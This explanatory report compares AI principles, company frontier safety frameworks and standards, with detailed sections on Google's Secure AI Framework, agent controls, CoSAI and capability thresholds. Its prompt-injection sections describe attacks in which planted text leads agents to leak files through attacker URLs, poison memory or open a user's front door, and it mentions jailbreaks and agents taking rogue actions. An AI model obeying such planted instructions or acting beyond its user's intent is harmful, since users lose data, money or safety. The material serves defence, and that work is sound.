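# From AI risk principles to company security frameworks, and how these compare with ISO and NIST standards

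## Principles, company frameworks and standards: what each is

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have endorsed general principles, for instance that AI should be secure, robust and under human control. A principle describes what AI should be like without specifying what anyone has to do. To act on principles, companies write frameworks, documents describing which risks they look for, which controls they apply and when they will train or release a model. A control is a specific measure that changes a risk, such as an access rule, an input filter or a required approval. A risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

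Standards bodies, chiefly the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), publish instructions for managing AI risk. So does the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency whose AI guidance is voluntary. Lawmakers in the European Union, South Korea and California have more recently added legal duties. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, says these duties are too new to assess in detail.

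To tell these kinds of document apart, it helps more to ask who writes them, whom they bind and how they change than to go by their titles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, calls its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) "the first intergovernmental standard on AI", though no auditor could certify a company against it. Companies use "policy", "framework" and, at the chipmaker NVIDIA, "risk assessment" for much the same kind of document.

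| Kind | Who writes it | Whom it binds | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Usually governments acting together | Nobody in law; those who endorse it make a political or public promise | The governments agree a revision |
| Company framework | The company | The company, for as long as it keeps the text | The company publishes a new version |
| Standard | Expert committees of a standards body | Nobody by default; organisations that adopt it, or whose contracts or laws require it | The committee revises it, usually over years |
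| Law | A legislature | Everyone within its scope | The legislature amends it |

Company frameworks change much faster than principles. The OECD's governing council adopted its principles in May 2019 and has revised them twice since. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. By 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, the ninth version listed in *Published company policies* by the research organisation METR. Frequent revision is defensible, since a company ought to act on what it learns about its models, but it is also the company that made the commitments that can rewrite them.

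The categories also overlap. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is a law that requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a company framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reproduces this clause. The developer still writes most of the framework's content itself.

### "Should", "shall" and "will"

In the drafting conventions of ISO and most other standards bodies, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks guidance. An auditor can check whether an organisation has met a requirement, but no organisation can fail an audit against guidance. ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, consists of guidance. ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation runs its AI processes, contains requirements, and a company can be certified as meeting them.

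The OECD principles use "should" throughout. The OECD says its Recommendations are not legally binding. They are a political commitment, and the governments that adhere to them are expected to do their best.

Companies tend to write "will", which is harder to classify. It commits a company to more than "should" does, but does not by itself let outsiders enforce the promise. Some companies also promise less than others. In the excerpts METR collected, Amazon states that its developers "will apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, whereas xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". What a company has bound itself to do depends first on the verb, and then on words like "appropriate".

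### Security and safety

AI security means protecting an AI system, while AI safety means preventing harm that the system does. Security engineers divide their task into confidentiality (nobody reads or copies what they should not), integrity (nobody tampers with the system or its data) and availability (the system keeps running). *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives examples of systems that have one without the other. A self-driving car that drives well in ordinary conditions may still be open to remote hacking, and a medical system that keeps its records private may still give biased advice.

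The two also need different tools, because a measure that works well against accidents may do nothing against an attacker. Lin and colleagues give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver recomputes it to see whether noise has corrupted anything. But an attacker who alters the message can also compute a new checksum to match, so the sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key.

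Researchers disagree about whether deliberate misuse is a safety or a security problem. Lin and colleagues classify problems by intent, so accidents and design flaws count as safety problems and attacks count as security problems. Under their scheme, tricking a chatbot past its filters to obtain malicious code is a security failure. Bengio and colleagues define safety as being unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and use security to mean resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks. Their usage fits company documents better, because when AI developers write about safety, they very often mean stopping users from getting help with a weapon, which is deliberate misuse.

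Companies cover both safety and security in their frameworks, partly because a security failure can create a safety risk. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The theft is an ordinary breach of confidentiality, but people worry about what the thief might then do with the model. This is why company safety frameworks also deal with locks and access rights. METR found provisions on weight security in 11 of the 12 frameworks it compared, all except that of the South Korean firm Naver.

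Prompt injection leads companies in the other direction, from security into safety. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, so that the system obeys the attacker. It is most serious for AI agents, which use tools to take actions such as sending messages or running code. An agent that reads a web page with hidden instructions might send out its user's private files. Lin and colleagues trace part of the weakness to the model's own behaviour, because it can follow such instructions too readily. To stop the attack, a security team therefore has to consider how the model behaves as well as who can log in.

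Some companies explicitly combine security and safety. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines them separately, then treats them as complementary parts of one risk framework. NVIDIA's paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) also separates the two clearly at first, then examines security "through the lens of user safety".

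### Where the principles come from

Most of the principles that AI companies cite go back to four texts. The oldest is the OECD Recommendation, which the OECD's council of ministers adopted on 22 May 2019. The council updated the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles on 3 May 2024. The five principles cover inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, accountability and, in principle 1.4, "robustness, security and safety". Under principle 1.4, AI systems should pose no unreasonable safety or security risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that behaves badly, but the text does not explain how to secure AI systems.

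The White House went into more detail. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The eight commitments are grouped under safety, security and trust. In the third commitment, the companies promise "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text as it stood that September, lists measures that are already close to controls: limit access to people whose job requires it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store and handle the weights in a secure environment.

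The commitments are narrower in scope than their headings suggest. Those that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than the best the company has already produced. The July wording, as GovAI quotes it, used the industry's frontier as the threshold instead, which would have excluded a company still catching up. The signatories also intended the commitments to lapse once regulation covered substantially the same issues.

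The G7 governments followed with the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023 (European Commission, 2023). Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs hosts the text. The code lists 11 voluntary actions and builds on the OECD principles, and the governments intend to update it. Action 6 calls for robust security controls, including physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. Action 10 encourages organisations to help develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.

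Unlike the White House commitments, the Hiroshima code has a standing reporting system. The first round opened in February 2025 and produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, with pledges from more than 50 organisations. These included Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also a preparatory school, so the total doesn't show how many leading developers take part.

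The request for company frameworks came in the fourth text. On 21 May 2024, around the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. "Frontier" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, the signatories promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain how they will stay below them. They also promise not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. The security commitment is to put "robust security controls" around unreleased model weights. The signatories also repeat the White House sentence on cybersecurity and insider threats almost word for word, so companies that had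 signed in 2023 were making that promise again.

### How many companies wrote a framework

Each signatory committed to publishing a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed just before that summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of signatories to 20.

Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025, the date of METR's latest full comparison: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories with nothing published: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two are hard to classify because IBM summarised the governance practices it already had and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

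Some of the twelve frameworks came before the summit. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in its report series on implementing these frameworks. But more than half appeared in 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The deadline probably led several companies to publish sooner than they otherwise would have.

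All twelve are frontier safety frameworks, in which a company ties severe risks from its most capable models to thresholds, safeguards and release decisions. They usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires stated safeguards.

The other kind is the security control framework, in which a company lists risks to AI systems and the controls against each. Google's Secure AI Framework is the main example. Cisco's framework is another, although it also covers safety.

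### Coverage, method and enforceability

Company frameworks, standards and official guidance differ on many points, but three decide most of what they are worth in practice.

Coverage is the range of risks and systems a document deals with. The OECD principles apply to all kinds of AI systems and extend to labour rights and intellectual property. Bengio and colleagues report that most frontier safety frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and models that act autonomously.

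Method is how an organisation gets from a suspected risk to a decision. The organisation first needs to set risk criteria, which it uses to judge whether a risk is acceptable. It then changes the risks that do not meet them, a step ISO calls risk treatment and companies usually call mitigation or safeguard. The risk that remains is the residual risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. The Frontier Model Forum describes a version with two thresholds. The developer first asks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the developer asks whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model or train it further.

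Enforceability concerns what happens when a company does not do what the document requires. The company may be fined, lose a certificate, get bad publicity or face no consequence, depending on who is entitled to check and whether the wording is exact enough for anyone to recognise a breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the non-profit SaferAI, assessed all twelve frontier safety frameworks and found commitments so vague that it is hard to determine whether a company has kept them.

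## How a principle becomes a security control

A company that endorses the OECD principle of "robustness, security and safety" still has to decide what its engineers should build, who is responsible for it and how to check that it works. One can divide this work into nine steps, from the principle to the evidence. Companies split and name the steps differently, and ISO covers the middle ones under risk assessment and risk treatment. Each step uses the result of the previous one, so an early mistake usually carries through to the end.

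| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Values, laws and public promises | A statement of what the system should be like | It is too vague for anyone to test |
| System boundary | The principle and the intended use | A list of what belongs to the system, including data, tools and suppliers | The team leaves out a part that an attacker can reach |
| Assets | The boundary | An inventory of what needs protection | Nobody knows about a dataset, a model or an account |
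| Threats | The inventory and knowledge of attackers | Ways in which each asset could come to harm | The team copies a general list or fixes on the newest attack |
| Risk statement | A threat and an asset | A cause, an event and a consequence, with an estimate of probability and severity | It names a topic, such as "prompt injection", and no consequence |
| Control | The risk statement and the risk criteria | A measure that changes the probability or the severity | The measure changes neither, or gets in the way so much that staff bypass it |
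| Owner | The control | One person or team with the authority to run it | Two parties each assume that the other is responsible |
| Test | The control and the risk statement | A result that could have come out badly | The test measures something else |
| Evidence | Test results, logs and approvals | A record that an outsider can check | The record proves only that a policy exists |

### The steps for an agent that pays refunds

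Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails and issue refunds. The shop has promised that its AI will be secure and under human control. Nobody can test that promise, because it leaves open whom the agent should be secure against and which decisions need a human. A tester can try to break a narrower rule, such as one that lets only a customer with a valid claim or an authorized employee make the agent pay out money.

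The team next draws the system boundary. The agent needs a model, a mailbox, a customer database, a payment service and the instructions that its developers wrote. A team that draws the boundary around the model alone will leave out the payment service and, with it, most of the possible harm. *SAIF in the real world*, a guide by Chuvakin and Stone from Google's cloud business, compares three invented uses of a language model. An assistant for new employees and a public chatbot are both open to prompt injection, but the chatbot is at greater risk because anyone on the internet can reach it. The risk is greatest for "SupportBot 3000", an agent that can cancel orders and make replacement purchases. Because the same attack carries a different risk in each case, a team learns little from assessing "the risk of prompt injection" without a specific use in mind.

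The shop's assets include its money, its customers' personal data and the login details that the agent uses. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, another Google paper, by Grzelak, Olive and Pande, recommends a central inventory of data, models, controls and systems, with the intended use of each. Even a complete inventory can mislead if it puts an asset in the wrong category. Some model file formats allow code that can run as soon as someone loads the file, so a team that has listed its models as data may never scan them as it scans software. *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI* (Srinivasan and Rao, 2026) describes an incident in which loading a model file gave an attacker remote control of a machine.

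The team can start with an existing list of threats, such as Google's list or NIST's control overlays, which adapt NIST's general security controls to one kind of system. Grzelak and colleagues advise combining such a list with intelligence about real attackers' goals and methods. The shop might expect fraudsters who want refunds, insiders who change the agent's instructions, and ordinary errors by the model. One resulting risk statement is that an outsider sends an email with hidden instructions, the agent obeys them, and the shop pays a refund it does not owe. Possible controls include a filter on incoming email, which lowers the probability, and a limit on refund size, which lowers the severity. If one supplier provides the model and another the email software, someone also has to be responsible for the filter between them.

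Testing is harder for AI than for ordinary software. Suppose the shop sends its filter 500 abusive emails and the filter blocks 490. This doesn't show that the filter can catch emails with hidden instructions, which may be polite. Even a test with those emails would prove less than a similar test of ordinary software. Grzelak and colleagues point out that the same prompt can produce different responses at different times, and that no sample of inputs can rule out a bad response to one that an attacker has crafted. They suggest adding a layer of ordinary, predictable filtering around the model, which engineers can test separately. The shop should keep the dated results, the agent's logs and the name of whoever approved the release, because a written policy of filtering emails doesn't show that the filtering happens or works.

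### Google's Secure AI Framework

The most detailed published case is Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), launched in June 2023. Google's *Why SAIF?* describes it as a public version of the company's internal framework, meant for any organisation that creates AI models, products or features. SAIF is security guidance, and Google handles fairness and safety through other practices. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced the current version, SAIF 2.0, on 6 October 2025. This version adds guidance on AI agents.

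At the top are six elements:

1. Extend existing security foundations to AI.
2. Bring AI into the organisation's detection of and response to attacks.
3. Automate defences, to keep up with old and new threats.
4. Make controls consistent across the organisation's platforms.
5. Adapt controls, with faster feedback as the organisation deploys AI.
6. Assess the risks of AI in the context of the business process around it.

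None of these elements is a control. An organisation could automate one defence and claim to have automated its defences, and no test would show the claim to be wrong. Google says the elements don't have to be carried out in the order listed. Chuvakin and Stone begin with the sixth, because a team has to know what a model is for before it can judge the risk.

Google's SAIF risk map is more specific and covers the boundary, asset and threat steps. *SAIF risk map components* divides AI development into four areas. Data covers the sources, the filtering and the final training set. Infrastructure covers the code, the training process, storage and the systems that run the model. The model area includes the handling of inputs and outputs, and the application area covers the product that people use, along with any agents and plugins. Data has its own area because it partly determines how the model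 behaves, as code does in ordinary software, so someone who changes the training data can change the model's behavior without changing any code.

Google's *SAIF Risk Map* covers 15 risks. It marks where each risk enters, where people can notice it and where they can reduce it, which are often different places. Data poisoning, for example, can enter before a company has collected the data, and the first sign may be strange behaviour in the finished model. Google's *Risks* matches each risk to controls and to the parties who can apply them. These parties are model creators, who train or develop models, and model consumers, who build products with them.

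| Risk | What happens | Where it enters | Who can act | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone alters training data to degrade the model or plant a backdoor | Data | Creators | Data cleaning, integrity checks, access control, inventory, secure tooling |
| Unauthorised training data | A developer trains on data it may not use | Data | Creators | Data cleaning |
| Model source tampering | Someone alters the model's code, dependencies or weights | Infrastructure | Creators | Integrity checks, access control, inventory, secure tooling |
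| Excessive data handling | A company keeps or uses user data beyond its policies | Data, infrastructure | Creators | User data management |
| Model exfiltration | Someone steals the model | Infrastructure | Both | Access control, inventory, secure tooling |
| Model deployment tampering | Someone alters the software that runs the model | Infrastructure | Both | Secure tooling |
| Denial of ML service | Someone overloads the model with costly queries | Application, model | Consumers | Application access management |
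| Model reverse engineering | Someone clones the model by studying its answers | Application | Consumers | Application access management |
| Insecure integrated component | An attacker exploits a plugin or library connected to the model | Application | Consumers | Agent permissions |
| Prompt injection | The model obeys instructions planted in its input | Model | Both | Input and output filtering, adversarial training and testing |
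| Model evasion | Small changes to an input cause a wrong answer | Model | Both | Adversarial training and testing |
| Sensitive data disclosure | The model reveals private data | Several areas | Both | Privacy technology, user data management, output filtering |
| Inferred sensitive data | The model works out private facts about a person | Several areas | Both | Training data management, output filtering |
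| Insecure model output | An application passes on harmful output unchecked | Model | Consumers | Output filtering |
| Rogue actions | An agent does something its user did not intend | Application | Consumers | Agent permissions, user approval, output filtering |

Creators alone can act on four of the risks, consumers alone on five, and both on six. This division helps an organisation find an owner for each risk by narrowing the choice to a role. It works least well where both can act, because each may leave the job to the other. Google's decision to assign agents' rogue actions to consumers alone is also debatable, because prompt injection is one of the main causes and creators share responsibility for it. Google sells models to companies in the consumer role, so it has an interest in how responsibility is divided.

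Matching controls to risks takes judgement, and Google's own pages differ slightly. Google's risk list gives three controls for model theft, and its *Risk Self Assessment* adds a fourth, integrity management. Google doesn't rank the 15 risks or estimate how much a control reduces any of them. An organisation can use the map to find controls it has forgotten, but it has to estimate the residual risk itself.

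Curry and Chuvakin (2025) report that customers wanted more detail on implementation. Their post announces a technical paper by Curry and Beanish with the same title, *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*. The paper covers 24 controls in six groups: data, infrastructure, model, application, assurance and governance. The eight assurance and governance controls, such as attack exercises and staff policies, apply to every risk. For each control, the paper separates what Google does by default from what the customer should consider adding.

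At this level, the translation from principle to control is nearly complete. A reader can trace the principle that AI should be robust to the risk of model source tampering, and from there to the control of integrity management. For that control, Curry and Beanish suggest a setting that blocks any software package without a trusted signature from running. An engineer can test it in a few minutes by trying to run an unsigned package. Curry and Beanish don't always say who should implement a control. They do for cleaning training data, for example, but not for access controls on models and weights. Most of their suggestions are Google Cloud products, so a company that uses another cloud has to find equivalents.

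### The self-assessment

Google offers a questionnaire to help organisations find their own gaps. Google first asks how an organisation uses generative AI, then asks 12 questions about its practices, such as whether it has a complete inventory of its models and datasets. The resulting report lists the relevant risks, the risks the organisation has mitigated, and suggested controls.

The tool's weakness is that the organisation assesses itself. Google doesn't collect the answers, asks for no proof and disclaims liability. Several questions depend on the word "robust", which each respondent can interpret generously. For prompt injection, the tool's report uses answers about whether the organisation performs adversarial testing and training, and whether it builds or deploys agents. These answers don't show how many attacks succeeded. Google presents the tool as a way to start conversations,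 and it seems fine for that, but it would be very weak evidence for a customer or a regulator.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the risk that most clearly separates AI security from older software security. A language model typically receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has fetched as one prompt. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) explains that current models do not rigorously separate these parts. A sentence in a fetched document can therefore work as a command. Developers can mark the parts with special symbols and train the model to respect them, which makes attacks harder but does not guarantee that they will fail.

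Google distinguishes direct prompt injection, where the user types the malicious instruction, from indirect prompt injection, where the model reads it in a document, email or website. Google also counts jailbreaks, in which users write prompts to get around a model's restrictions, as a kind of prompt injection. Indirect injection is usually the greater concern for agents, because an attacker without access to the agent can still put instructions in text or images that the agent will process.

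The damage depends on what the agent can do. Díaz and colleagues focus on rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data. To steal data, an attacker might get the agent to open a private file and then visit a web address that contains the file's contents, which the attacker's server records. An attack can also take effect much later. If an agent stores a malicious "fact" in its memory, the agent may act on that "fact" during an unrelated task. Google's *Focus on Agents* describes a rule hidden in a calendar invitation that makes the agent open the user's front door when the user later says an unrelated word.

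Rogue actions can happen without an attacker. An agent asked to "email Mike about the project update" may pick the wrong Mike and send him confidential material. Filtering for malicious text would not prevent this, which is one reason to limit the actions themselves.

### Three principles for agents

Google has published its principles for agents, the controls that follow from them, and the technical systems those controls need. Díaz and colleagues set out three principles.

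The first principle is that an agent must have well-defined human controllers. The matching control is user approval, especially for critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting a lot of data or moving a lot of money. For this to work, the agent needs its own identity, and the system needs a way to tell commands from the agent's controllers apart from all other text. Prompt injection exploits the difficulty of making that distinction.

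The second principle is that an agent's powers must be limited. Security engineers have long given each user only the permissions their job requires. Díaz and colleagues also want an agent's permissions to change with the task, so that an agent cannot delete files while it is helping with creative writing. Google Cloud advises against giving agents accounts with broad access and recommends that they pass the user's identity and permissions to every tool. The shop's agent could then open the records of only the customer it is dealing with.

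The third principle, observability, means that people can see what the agent did and, where feasible, how it planned to do it. The control is to log inputs, tools, outputs and preferably intermediate reasoning. Logs help only if somebody or something examines them. Srinivasan and Rao describe a 2025 attack through an agent integration that exposed more than 700 customer environments at the software company Salesforce for ten days without setting off an alert.

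To enforce the principles, Díaz and colleagues combine two layers of defence. The first is a policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the model. It intercepts each action before the agent carries it out, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. In their example, the engine blocks purchases above $500 and asks for confirmation of those between $100 and $500. It can also consider earlier events, for instance by blocking external emails after the agent has read something from a suspicious source. Such rules are predictable and easy to audit, but they miss context. For example, an email sent after the agent reads a document may be what the user wanted or an attempt to steal data.

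The second layer uses AI models to judge what fixed rules cannot. Developers train the main model on examples of attacks, and smaller models check inputs and outputs for signs of an attack. These defences can adapt to context, but a new kind of attack may fool them. Díaz and colleagues think neither layer is enough by itself. Their engineering argument is convincing, but they give no figures for how often attacks get past the layers, separately or together, so a reader cannot work out the residual risk.

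Google assigns all three agent controls to model consumers. In a separate questionnaire, the *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, Google asks seven questions on matters such as identity, user control and testing. On testing, it asks whether the organisation has tried prompt injection attacks on its agent, but not what the results were.

### The refund agent in numbers

Controls of this kind can make a risk look very small. In the following calculation all the numbers are invented. The shop's agent reads 50,000 emails a month and can issue refunds of up to $5,000. One email in 10,000 carries a prompt injection, so five arrive each month, and 20% of them succeed. That makes one successful attack a month. If the attacker always takes the maximum, the expected loss is:

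50,000 × 1/10,000 × 20% × $5,000 = $5,000 a month

The shop then adds a filter, which cuts the success rate to 5%, and a rule that the agent cannot refund more than $100 without human approval. If the human rejects every fraudulent request above $100, the expected loss becomes:

50,000 × 1/10,000 × 5% × $100 = $25 a month

| Controls | Successful attacks a month | Loss from each | Expected monthly loss |
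|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Filter only | 0.25 | $5,000 | $1,250 |
| Cap only | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| Filter and cap | 0.25 | $100 | $25 |

The cap reduces the loss by a factor of 50 and the filter by a factor of four. The cap is also easier to test, because an engineer can tell the agent to pay $101 and see whether the money leaves the account. The filter's 5% figure depends on which attacks the testers thought of.

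The residual risk of $25 a month, which almost any manager would accept, is calculated as if attacks happened independently and at a steady rate, like accidents. But an attacker who finds a method that works will repeat it. If each new wording has a 5% chance of success, a fraudster needs 20 attempts on average to find one that gets through, and each attempt takes no more effort than sending an email. That wording will probably keep working until someone notices, so the 5% no longer applies. If the fraudster sends it 1,000 times from different accounts, the shop loses $100,000, or 4,000 times the monthly estimate.

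The $100 cap doesn't stop this, since each refund is within it. The shop also needs a limit on the total. If the agent can pay out no more than $500 a day without approval, a 30-day month can cost at most $15,000, however good the attacker's wording is. An alert for a sudden rise in refunds might end the attack sooner. On busy days, though, these limits will make honest customers wait for a human. The human may also approve requests carelessly after seeing hundreds of them, and then the assumption behind the $100 figure fails as well.

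A month without a successful attack would be weak evidence that the shop's filter works. Even if attacks were independent, 78% of months would pass without a successful one with the filter, and 37% would without it. Testing gives better evidence. A filter that lets through one attack in 20 has about a 5% chance of stopping 60 in a row, so the shop would need about 60 tests without a failure to be reasonably confident that its filter does better than that. The result would hold only for the kinds of attack it tested.

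The calculation covers only refunds. The same agent can read customers' addresses and order histories, and an instruction to email these to a stranger would not trigger the cap. The shop needs a separate risk statement, with its own controls, for this kind of data leak.

### CoSAI and the question of ownership

Google has since given part of SAIF to an industry coalition, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). CoSAI began on 18 July 2024, when Adkins and Venables announced it for Google in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (2024). Its founding sponsors include Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. CoSAI's charter (2024) kept SAIF separate from the coalition's work but left Google free to contribute from it. Google did so in 2025, according to *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI*, published on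 16 September 2025 by OASIS Open, the standards consortium that hosts CoSAI.

The donation included the risk map, which CoSAI now maintains and expands as the CoSAI Risk Map. Google still publishes its own version with 15 risks, so the two maps may diverge. The donation gave other companies a say in the contents, but Google has kept considerable influence. According to CoSAI, one of the two co-chairs of its governing board comes from Google and the other from Cisco.

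CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) goes further than Google on ownership. It replaces creators and consumers with eight roles, including separate ones for companies that supply data, run the model, provide the computing platform or sell software for building agents. Its central rule is that each component has exactly one accountable party.

CoSAI uses the example of a chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection to show how accountability can be divided. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers' systems from one another. The application developer should have checked the inputs and restricted the chatbot's access to the database, and the organisation that deployed it should have classified the data and prepared for incidents.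 Without this division, CoSAI expects each party to blame another.

This division of responsibility improves on "both can act", particularly for the model provider, which can no longer leave injection entirely to its customers. But four parties are still accountable for parts of one incident, and CoSAI cannot compel any of them. A company that wants this division to be binding has to write it into its contracts. Whatever the contracts say, an injured customer will usually go to the company they dealt with. CoSAI cites a Canadian ruling that made an airline pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the airline's bereavement policy.

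The coalition's remit is also narrower than its name might suggest. DailyAI's *Big Tech AI names join the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)* (2024) quotes a passage of the charter that puts bias, misinformation, malware generation and phishing content out of scope. Google's own risk list is slightly wider, since it mentions phishing emails under insecure model output. The risk of a model writing malware on request falls mostly under frontier safety frameworks and their capability thresholds.

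### Other companies' frameworks

Cisco and NVIDIA each cover safety and security in one document. This suits agents well, because the refund agent can lose the shop's money through an attack or through its own mistake, and the same cap limits both losses. Google separates safety from security, which makes it easier to give the work to an existing security team, but no team may take responsibility for harms that involve both.

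The security vendor Pillar Security organises its framework by where AI components are located. *Introducing SAIL 2.0 Framework* assigns agent configurations and models in a company's source code to one zone and agents on managed cloud platforms to another, because different people own them. A security team could find an owner more quickly with these zones than with Google's two roles. Pillar Security sells products for the problems it describes, so its list of risks deserves the same caution as Google's list of cloud products.

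## Capability thresholds and the security of model weights

In a frontier safety framework, the safeguards depend on what the model can do, whereas a control such as a spending cap on a shop's refund agent is needed however capable the model is. The company promises that if a model crosses a capability threshold, the matching safeguards will be in place before the company goes further. This lets a company commit early without having to build safeguards against abilities its models do not yet have.

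### From a risk domain to a release decision

The company first chooses risk domains, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each domain, it works out how a model could lead to severe harm and which abilities the model would need. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines each threshold, called a critical capability level, as the minimal set of those abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

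Next, the company has to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. It can't test this by asking volunteers to build a weapon with the model, so it relies on substitutes such as exam questions, simulated tasks and expert judgement. The tests also have to give early warning, because the company may not test again for months and needs time to build safeguards. Google DeepMind therefore sets an "alert threshold" for each critical level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score of 80 on some test marks dangerous ability and that scores rise by 10 points between assessments. The alert then has to be set at 70 or lower. If scores start rising by 20 points, an alert at 70 is too late, because a model could score 69 without triggering it and its successor could score 89.

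An alert leads to analysis, but not necessarily to safeguards. If Google DeepMind concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test has turned out to be too easy, but it also lets the company move a threshold that its model has just crossed. Anthropic's first policy required a fixed sixfold safety buffer between the tested model and the threshold. Anthropic dropped that requirement in October 2024, arguing that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

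A test also has to bring out the best the model can do, since attackers will try hard to do the same. Google DeepMind therefore gives models extra tools and computing power in its tests. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect any outsider to try much harder than its own staff. For the AI research threshold, it may also use its own research progress as evidence.

The safeguards a company promises come in two types. Deployment safeguards limit what people can get out of a model, for instance with filters, checks on users and monitoring. Security safeguards stop people from stealing or altering the model. If both are good enough, the company goes ahead. If not, it can strengthen them, restrict access to the model or hold it back.

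### Risk indicators and control indicators

Risk managers have names for the measurements on each side. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how large a risk has become, and a key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. An if-then promise pairs the two:

If the risk indicator reaches r, the control indicator must be at least c.

For example, a company might decide that once a model enables 30% of novices to pass a test of planning laboratory work, its filters must withstand 1,000 hours of attack by experts. If 35% of novices pass with the model's help and experts break its filters after 400 hours, the model is not ready for release. Anyone who has both results can see this, even if they would rather release the model. The company still has to justify separately why 1,000 hours is the right number.

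Companies rarely publish such exact pairs of risk and control indicators. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve as risk indicators, and its recommended security levels come close to control indicators. Anthropic's main control indicator for chemical and biological weapons is relative, requiring its filters to be at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", models that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content. As attackers improve, a filter could meet this standard and still protect less than it used to.

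Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes an automated system that attacks the company's biological weapons filters, and compares the system's results with those of outsiders who had competed for rewards. Across 24 cases (eight questions for each of three generations of filters), the system beat the best human attempt in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the human contests took weeks or months. The system helps Anthropic find weaknesses, but it also makes a control indicator based on hours of human effort look doubtful. Once attackers have a similar system, they may need only a day or two to break a filter that would withstand people for weeks.

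### Why weights need protection of their own

Deployment safeguards work only while the model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters and train it to stop refusing requests. A developer can close an abusive account or repair a filter, but it can't recall a stolen file. Its evidence about how well the filters work also doesn't apply to the stolen copy.

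Weights are also harder to protect than most secrets. A company has to load them onto many machines to serve customers, and its researchers need to work with the model every day. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding list of the controls it planned for its next security standard. An employee who wanted access to the weights would have to use a hardware authentication device, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. Researchers would get tools that let them work without touching the weights directly. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights that would set off an alarm if anyone tried to take them.

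Most of these are ordinary security controls like those in Google's SAIF, and an engineer could test them one by one. Deciding how many a company needs is harder, and depends on who might attack it.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a US research organisation. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should be able to stop.

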